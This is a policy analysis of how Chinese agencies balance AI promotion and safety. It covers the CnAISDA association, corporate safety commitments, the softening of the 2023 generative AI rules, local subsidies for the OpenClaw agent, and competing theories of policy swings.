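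The association's members test models, but they did so before it existed. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS of Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes, already covered most of the eight members. They also join other groups readily. Gao reports in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* that the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were among 58 founding members of a committee on AI security governance that Alibaba's cloud business, Huawei and others had initiated. Joining one more network takes such institutions little effort, so the impressive list of members isn't strong evidence of a new commitment.

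In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference that July, defends this arrangement. He argues that China is building a network that includes the association, in which the Shanghai laboratory supplies much of the testing technology while Tsinghua and Zeng's group work out which risks to test for. In his view, China doesn't need a single institute on the British model, and foreigners who kept asking where its AI safety institute was may have asked the wrong question.

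This is a persuasive account of where the expertise lies, but Triolo concedes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings affect a regulator's decision. The association doesn't fill that gap. If two laboratories both discovered that a new model could hack a bank, neither would have to tell the association, and the association couldn't make the developer fix it.

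### The companies' safety commitments

The association's most concrete product is a set of safety commitments by companies, but the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released the original version in December 2024, two months before the association's launch. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed that version, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. It closely resembled the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries had made at the Seoul summit that May.

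The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect their data, secure their infrastructure, be open about how their models work and advance research on frontier safety. Signatories of the Seoul version made an important further promise, to set risk thresholds and act if a model reached them.

In July 2025 the association hosted a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference, where CAICT and the alliance reissued the commitments.

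| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First five commitments | Teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency | Unchanged |
| Sixth commitment | Advance frontier safety research, including on agents and robots | Prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk settings; agents and robots no longer mentioned |
| Seventh commitment | None | Take part in international dialogue and share good practice |
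| Companies | 17 | Five more |

The new sixth commitment is broader because it covers preventing risks as well as studying them. It is also vaguer. It doesn't define "frontier" risks and drops the two technologies that the first version named, so a company could satisfy it by checking whether its chatbot helps people commit fraud.

The larger number of signatories is less impressive than it looks. The five newcomers, Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, are better known for phones, telecoms equipment and cybersecurity than for building the most advanced models. DeepSeek, which does build them, was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers. Concordia AI describes the five as joining the original 17, so the commitments' website may have kept the earlier signatories on its list. DeepSeek's absence doesn't prove that it had withdrawn its promise, but the association evidently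 couldn't get China's most famous AI company to renew it in public.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the companies keep their commitments. CAICT collected 43 examples of how companies carry them out, but Concordia AI found the published summaries fairly generic. AI Frontiers reports that Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and that MiniMax and 01.AI followed in early 2025, but that none of the three had done what it promised by October 2025.

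If anyone in government follows up on the Chinese commitments, it will probably be MIIT. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice minister, chairs the alliance's strategic committee, and a serving MIIT official attended the alliance's meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The association gave the commitments an international audience, and the only entirely new commitment concerns talking to foreigners.

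### The Shanghai workshop

The latest event the association has publicised was a closed evening workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, held at the World AI Conference on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and several other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists among the co-hosts three Tsinghua centres and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank that specialises in explaining China to foreigners.

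Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, opened the workshop. He divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", by which he presumably meant that people who rely on AI lose the ability to think for themselves. He also described Tsinghua's work on automated safety tests.

The programme was more technical than that of the launch in Paris, whose theme was progress in AI technology and its applications. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Such models usually grade how well an organisation manages a problem, from improvised responses to tested routines. Participants also discussed how countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should have.

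Both technical subjects overlap with the CAC's standards work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that TC260's priorities for the year include assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities. At the first meeting of the committee's new AI working group in March, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory, called for countries to recognise each other's test results. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of the group, and the association's website has listed both Wei and Zhou as experts.

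The workshop may therefore have given foreigners an early look at ideas that could end up in Chinese standards. That would be useful to them, and their criticism might improve the standards. But Zhou and Wei's influence over the standards comes from their posts at TC260, not from the association.

### A diplomatic front or a platform for real concern

The sceptical reading is that the association exists to get China into international meetings. That would explain its English-only website, its launch in Paris and its events timed for large conferences. It would also explain its lack of money, since a body set up to attend meetings doesn't need to pay engineers. Singer and colleagues think the government's support probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

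China's treatment of the World AI Cooperation Organization strengthens this reading. On 16 July 2026, two days before the workshop, 29 countries signed its founding treaty, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China. The organization has a headquarters in Shanghai, and Xi presented it as a milestone. Its main work is to help developing countries acquire and use AI. China's leadership can evidently build an institution when it wants one badly enough, and it put much more effort into this organization than into the AI safety association.

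The other reading is based on the founders' concern about extreme risks, which is older than any safety institute. Fu led work on AI principles in 2019 that called for AI to be safe and controllable. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, chaired the committee behind the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which called for AI to stay under human control. Nobody had yet proposed a network of safety institutes, so they can't have taken those positions in order to join one.

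They also say alarming things at home, where doing so brings less diplomatic advantage. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, collects similar statements. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. The memo is good evidence of what these people think, but it isn't a fair sample of Chinese opinion because MIRI was looking for encouraging quotations.

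It is much harder to show that the association has turned their concern into policy. Singer and colleagues thought it might be influencing the leadership, citing a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which Xi spoke about unprecedented risks. But the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which isn't one of the association's eight members. The session also came only ten weeks after the Paris launch. The founders had been advising officials for years, so any influence they had in April probably came through those older ties.

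Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 is similarly hard to attribute to the association. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She doubts that he meant what safety researchers abroad mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models, which are now good enough that such risks seem less distant. If Lu is right, the leadership might have moved in the same direction without the association.

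Both readings can be true because they describe different people. The founders seem to have wanted a safety institute because they were worried about safety, while the government seems to have accepted a low-cost version because it wanted to take part in international discussions of AI safety. The government's motive better indicates what the association can do, because the government decides whether it gets money and powers.

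The association has had modest results even in diplomacy. There is no public sign that the international network has admitted it. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the academy and may discourage American researchers from working with it. Practical cooperation has mostly been with individual members. Singapore worked with the Beijing academy on finding weaknesses in AI systems, and the Shanghai laboratory has used the British institute's testing software. When Sheehan advised Americans on whom to talk to in China, he recommended the CAC for testing and the NDRC for broad AI policy, and discussed the association mainly in a footnote.

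### What there is to fuse

The association's record on the five tests of fused functions is mostly blank.

| Test | The association's position |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | No known law or regulation gives it a duty to promote AI or to limit its harms |
| Superior | Reportedly the NDRC, though its members have several different superiors |
| Staff and money | None of its own that anyone has reported |
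| Power to block | None |
| Safety information | No known right to receive test results or incident reports |

The association funds no AI projects, sets no growth targets, writes no binding rules and can't stop a product, so it performs neither of the two functions in its name. The multitask problem can't arise in the usual way because the association has no promotional work to draw effort away from safety. It may face a different problem, the temptation to measure itself by its audience, since Tsinghua's report on the launch highlights more than 140,000 online viewers.

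Some members, such as the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, do combine AI development and safety functions, but they did so before 2025 and would continue to without the association. The association's name is therefore not proof that the two functions have merged.

The association looks fused only on the test of superiors, and China isn't unusual in this. Britain's institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow, and the American institute belongs to the Department of Commerce. Both institutes have their own technical staff, which gives them some protection from their departments' other aims. The Chinese association has no staff whose careers depend on safety work for the association itself, so it would have less protection if its patron objected to a finding.

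The NDRC's patronage would matter much more if the government gave the association real work, such as testing every advanced Chinese model before release. The NDRC could then be the first to learn that a national champion's new model had failed the tests, unless the association also sent its results directly to the CAC.

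## Three episodes that show who decides

Chinese agencies settle most of their disagreements in private, and nobody could tell from an organisation chart what would happen if the NDRC learned that a Chinese company's best new model had failed a safety test. Since 2023, though, three episodes have left enough of a public record for outsiders to follow part of the argument: the rewriting of the generative AI rules, a local rush to subsidise the AI agent OpenClaw, and the choice of officials to speak for China abroad.

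### The rewriting of the generative AI rules

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took public comments until 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The final rules came out two months later. The table compares the draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

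| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public | Services to the public; research and in-house use exempt |
| Accuracy of answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Company must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Company must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Company must take effective measures to improve these |
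| Security assessment and filing | Every public service | Only services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend them or cut them off | Warnings and limits also allowed; keep records and report |
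| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None |
| Foreign services that break Chinese rules | No clause | CAC can have them blocked |
| Development and security | No statement about their relative weight | Equal weight |
| Signatories | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

The Chinese draft already referred to services for the public (面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务), so the scope changed less than some early accounts suggested. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, for example, calls the words "to the public" an important addition. The draft did not make clear whether a company had to obey the rules while still developing such a service. The final version exempts research and internal use, and the law firm Han Kun (2023), in *平衡与发展*, thought this would greatly lighten the burden on developers.

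The change on accuracy mattered most to companies, because no developer can guarantee that a chatbot's answers are true. A service that answers a million factual questions a day and gets 99 percent of them right would have broken the draft rules 10,000 times a day, but it complies with the final version if it has taken effective measures to reduce errors. Dropping the three-month deadline also spared companies from retraining a model every few months to remove a handful of bad answers.

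Some clauses became stricter, however. Companies now had to report illegal content to the authorities, and the CAC gained a way to have foreign services blocked. The list of forbidden content grew to include material that harms the nation's interests and image. Angela Zhang (2024) writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the final version significantly watered down the draft. That is true of its cost to companies but not of its political content, which fits Xi's ranking of political security above development. Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store just before the final rules took effect.

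### Why the CAC softened its draft

There is good evidence that people outside the government influenced the text. The Carnegie Endowment reports that scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie chatbot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Many of the scholars' suggestions appeared in the final version.

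The evidence that other ministries forced the CAC to give way is more indirect. Angela Zhang thinks the text looks like a compromise reached after intense negotiations, with officials who favoured AI development prevailing over those who wanted strict controls. The China Project expected MOST to act as a counterweight to the CAC and saw the prominence of the NDRC and MOST among the signatories as a clear sign of an emphasis on innovation.

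But the CAC routinely writes a draft alone and then brings in other agencies to sign the final version, as Sheehan found in 2023. It does this partly to get their help with enforcement, so the six new signatories don't prove there was a dispute.

The order of the signatures doesn't prove much either, although the Carnegie Endowment treats the NDRC's second place as a sign of its rise. After the CAC, the signatories appear in the State Council's usual order: the NDRC, then the education, science, industry and police ministries. The last four signed the 2021 guidance on algorithms in the same order. If the order measured influence over AI, the education ministry would outrank the industry ministry. The NDRC's signature itself is better evidence of its new role, since it hadn't signed the earlier rules.

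The dates also leave doubt about who changed the draft. The order issuing the rules says that the CAC approved them at a meeting on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed, and that the six other agencies agreed to them, but it doesn't say when they agreed. If the CAC approved something close to the final text in May, it made most of its concessions very quickly, perhaps because it had already been listening to companies and scholars. If the other agencies rewrote the text in June, they had more influence than the order implies.

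Regulators may also have decided that chatbots are less dangerous than they first thought. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a chatbot gives each answer to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions. A chatbot that says the wrong thing about Taiwan to a few users therefore threatens the Party less than a viral post does. If the CAC reached this conclusion, it could have relaxed its rules without any pressure from the NDRC.

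Of these explanations, lobbying by companies and scholars has the most direct support, because the record includes their requests but not the NDRC's. Whichever explanation is right, the CAC kept what it cared about most. It remained the lead agency, and companies still needed its clearance before offering a general chatbot to the public.

### OpenClaw and the district subsidies

In March 2026, China's local and central governments disagreed over OpenClaw, a program that acts directly on a user's computer. OpenAI has since hired its creator, a foreign entrepreneur.

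On Saturday 7 March the Longgang district of Shenzhen published a plan to build an industry around OpenClaw. Regulators were already warning about the program's access to personal data, according to Reuters' *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. The district must have known about the risk, but its plan was also supported by central policy. A later Reuters story carried by the security news site teiss reports that Longgang cited a recent central government report backing future industries. Reuters also reports that, the same week, a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission counted an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people as part of its AI+ work.

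Other districts followed within days. Wuxi's high-tech zone published 12 measures on 9 March. Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counts six districts that issued draft packages within a week, with offers of up to 20 million yuan for one company. The nearly identical packages included free installation, cheap computing power and help for "one-person companies", whose owner would rely on AI agents instead of employees.

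Fortune (2026) describes Longgang's 10 million yuan as a grant, but Caixin Global (2026) separates project subsidies of up to 2 million yuan from seed funding of up to 10 million. Seed funding normally buys the investor a share of the company. The plans were drafts. *Shenzhen District Proposes Policy to Boost OpenClaw and OPC Development* (City News Service, 2026) reports that Longgang's AI and robotics agency had put the district's text out for public consultation.

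Central bodies responded in two ways. Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Technical bodies told everyone else how to use the program more safely. The National Vulnerability Database and other agencies had published detailed advice by 13 March, according to *China rushes to contain OpenClaw* (2026). CNCERT, the CAC's incident centre, and others had published a guide by 22 March, according to a list of headlines in DoNews' *openclaw*.

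Local enthusiasm for OpenClaw continued despite repeated warnings from central agencies, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. On 14 March, Shenzhen's Longgang district held an OpenClaw conference where engineers from Moonshot, a Chinese developer with its own version of the program, installed it for visitors for free. The Shenzhen government was also using a similar tool internally. Shenzhen Government Online describes an AI "digital employee", informally known as "Government Lobster" after OpenClaw's Chinese nickname, and quotes an assurance that it ran securely on a government network.

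The National Vulnerability Database belongs to MIIT (China Economic Review, *China issues security alert over Claude Code*, 2026), so one of the bodies issuing warnings answered to the ministry that promotes industrial AI. Its advice was in line with that of the CAC's incident centre, which is some evidence that an agency with both jobs can do the safety work promptly. But this was an easy test, because the advice didn't forbid anything, OpenClaw wasn't a Chinese company's flagship product, and MIIT's engineers were used to handling software vulnerabilities. In July the database also issued an alert advising users to remove or update Claude Code, an American coding tool, because of an alleged backdoor. A similar alert about a product that MIIT had helped to fund would be much stronger evidence of independence.

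The districts' behaviour fits the multitask model well. A district can count the companies it attracts, and it gets the credit for them. If an agent leaks a customer's bank details in another province, the district probably won't get the blame. These incentives could explain why Longgang's officials left the risks to Beijing, even if they weren't reckless.

### How the OpenClaw dispute ended

No government body seems to have publicly overruled another. In March the central government had no single policy on OpenClaw. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* describes the central government as tacitly allowing local experiments while staying cautious about security. In effect, Beijing protected its own offices and advised private users but let them decide for themselves.

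This arrangement gave both sides much of what they wanted. A designer in Longgang could get a subsidy to use an agent that a clerk in a state bank wasn't supposed to install. The arrangement also gave companies a reason to sell safer versions. According to DoNews headlines, Baidu and Tencent were selling businesses OpenClaw products with extra security controls by early April.

In May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their joint guidelines for agents. The timing suggests the craze gave them a reason to act, though they may have been working on the document before March. By September the excitement had faded, and the United States had more copies of OpenClaw running than China did (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*). Waning interest may have done as much as the guidelines to end the dispute.

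An account that looks only at national agencies cannot fully explain this episode. Even if the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT divided their work clearly, a district government could still spend public money to spread the use of a product that central bodies had just warned about.

### Who speaks for China abroad

China has sent a different kind of official to almost every important meeting on AI risk.

| Meeting | Who led for China | Domestic role |
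|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science | Research policy |
| US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Diplomacy |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier and Politburo member | Oversees MIIT |

Wu was a natural choice for Bletchley because he used to be an AI researcher and the meeting was about the risks of advanced models. China signed the summit's declaration, but Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warns against reading too much into this. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often said they feared being left out of international rule-making. China could have signed out of concern about AI, to stay involved in making the rules, or both.

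The Geneva delegation was the most complete. According to Sheehan's 2026 guide, the foreign ministry brought officials from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. No single agency could have spoken for both promoting and controlling AI. But the talks stalled. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Americans had brought some of their best technical people to discuss AI safety, while the Chinese side was more focused on foreign affairs and had other priorities. The department responsible for North America was in charge of the Chinese delegation, so the CAC's presence didn't help much.

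Sheehan suggests that China sent Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT, to Paris because the summit had moved its emphasis away from safety, not because the industrial side of the government had won. China was also taking the Paris meeting more seriously than the British one, to which it had sent a vice minister, a far lower rank. The launch of CnAISDA at a side event that week is another reason not to conclude that China had lost interest in safety.

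The next test is the dialogue that Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start at their summit in May 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, appeared to be leading for the United States. Sheehan thought Bessent's most logical counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with the United States and ran the NDRC until 2022. The NDRC would then be a natural choice to lead the Chinese delegation, though the foreign ministry's arms control department would be a strong alternative. Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, reportedly helped set up the talks.

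If He or the NDRC led the delegation, China's main promoter of AI would represent the country on AI risk. That might not be a serious concern, because an economic official would also lead the American side. It would matter if the dialogue turned to testing, because the people who know most about China's compulsory tests work at the CAC and the bodies under it. These bodies have little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials. Sheehan therefore recommends that the CAC lead a working group on testing, but doubts that it would lead the whole delegation.

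The dialogue now has a more urgent purpose. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents after a further summit in September. The channel's usefulness depends on the information that reaches it. If a Chinese model broke into an American company's network, the diplomat responsible for reporting it would need to hear about it quickly from CNCERT, MIIT or the developer.

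The choice of who leads a delegation is weak evidence of who holds power at home. The CAC writes most of the binding rules but led none of the three delegations, and MOST led the delegation at Bletchley just after it had lost its central role in AI policy. The host, the agenda and the rank of the other side's delegates seem to explain the choices better than any change in domestic control.

### The state security minister's article

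In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, joined the argument by publishing a call for an AI risk control system.

*China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen's article listed six dangers and named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a risk to Chinese infrastructure. China Daily reports that he also wrote about espionage, data protection and military affairs, and about hostile forces using AI to spread political rumours. He described the rumours in the strongest terms, as a direct threat to the country's political, institutional and ideological security.

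Chen called AI a strategic battleground among major powers and said China should promote it while strengthening security. He didn't ask for slower development. His ministry's interests probably influenced this position, because a threat from foreign models and foreign spies justifies a larger role for the Ministry of State Security without requiring Chinese companies to delay their products. Chen's predecessor had used the Party's doctrine in a similar way in 2020.

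The article appeared in a magazine that the CAC publishes. The CAC may have welcomed an ally with more political weight on security, or Chen may have wanted a role in the CAC's area of responsibility. Either way, the article was not a policy decision. Two months later, it was the NDRC that promised new AI laws, and it was still undecided who would run a new risk system.

### Does policy swing between control and growth?

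Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment have the best-known explanation for changes in Chinese AI policy. They argue that leaders tighten control when China's technology and economy look strong and loosen it when they look weak, partly because a government risks less by punishing its companies in a boom. Their paper divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
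|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; first binding algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; larger role for the NDRC |
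| Since early 2025 | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak; investment in AI start-ups down almost half in a year | Undecided at the time of writing |

The technological half of the argument fits these periods better than the economic half. Before 2020, growth was healthy and policy was loose. The crackdown began in 2020, the year with the weakest growth in the table, and the authorities stopped Ant Group's share sale that November. Leaders may have felt strong because China was recovering from the pandemic sooner than other countries. But then the theory is about their confidence, which outsiders can't measure directly and may be tempted to infer from the policy itself.

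The theory also uses "control" broadly. Its examples include a $2.8 billion antitrust fine for Alibaba, the near-destruction of the private tutoring industry and, more recently, reports that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These measures increased the Party's power over companies or protected secrets, but had little to do with limiting harm from AI systems. Leaders could increase their control over a developer without having its models tested.

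The 2023 episode fits the theory best. China had just fallen behind in AI, its economy was struggling, and the CAC loosened a strict draft within three months. The theory doesn't predict what happened after DeepSeek, because confidence in China's technology now favored tighter control while the weak economy favored looser rules. The government increased both promotion and control. It launched the AI+ initiative and introduced compulsory labels for AI-generated content within the same few months of 2025. In spring 2026 it adopted rules on AI companions, which a University of Cologne blog describes as the first national regulation devoted to such services, and then guidelines to spread AI agents.

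Filing numbers don't show a swing either. Companies completed 64 generative AI filings in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025. The increase doesn't prove that the CAC's attitude stayed the same, because the system was new and the industry was growing. But it shows that large numbers of products still got through after DeepSeek, despite any return to control.

Chen's article also complicates the theory that fear of falling behind makes leaders loosen control, because Chen cites the abilities of American models as a reason for more control. A foreign lead in hacking can frighten officials into both building faster and regulating more.

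### Bargaining and a steady priority on growth

The main rival theory is that policy results from bargaining among agencies, as fragmented authoritarianism predicts. Sheehan himself wrote in 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance, so the two theories are compatible. Leaders' confidence could decide which agencies have more power, and the agencies could then bargain over the details.

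Bargaining is a plausible account of 2023, but it explains the OpenClaw episode less well. The MIIT database and the CAC's incident centre gave similar warnings, which district officials ignored. The central government let the districts go ahead, with no visible negotiation between them in March.

In Angela Zhang's account, the Chinese government prioritizes growth more consistently. It makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has a standing reason not to regulate them harshly, and American export controls strengthen that reason. She thinks the 2023 rules were partly a signal to investors, officials and courts that the state wanted the industry to succeed. She also warns that this leniency could let regulation lag behind the technology until an accident or even a disaster happens.

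This account explains why Beijing tolerated the OpenClaw subsidies, and it fits the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which Sheehan describes as a Party phrase that long predates 2023. It fits less well with the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, which cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. Zhang attributes the leniency towards AI partly to the slump that followed, a view close to Singer and Sheehan's. A government that always put growth first also wouldn't have kept such tight political limits on chatbots.

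The legal scholars Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang argue that China pursues control and development at the same time, which is a simpler explanation than swings between the two. This fits the record since 2025. It also fits the 2023 rules, which eased companies' burdens while adding to the list of forbidden content. But it doesn't explain why the balance differed so much between 2021 and 2023.

Three episodes can't show which of these accounts is right. Someone who held any of them could have expected the softer text of 2023, so it is little help in choosing. The sample is also biased, because outsiders hear mainly about disputes that produce a published draft, a leaked notice or a local spending spree. If the NDRC regularly persuades the CAC to drop ideas before anyone writes them down, the public record will make the CAC look more independent than it is, and if the CAC regularly talks the NDRC out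 of risky programmes, the record will understate the CAC's influence.

In these episodes, the CAC took growth into account by giving up requirements that companies couldn't meet, and MIIT issued warnings of its own. Beijing doesn't control all the promotion done in its name. In March 2026, a district needed only a central slogan and a budget to start handing out software that state banks were reportedly telling their own staff to avoid.
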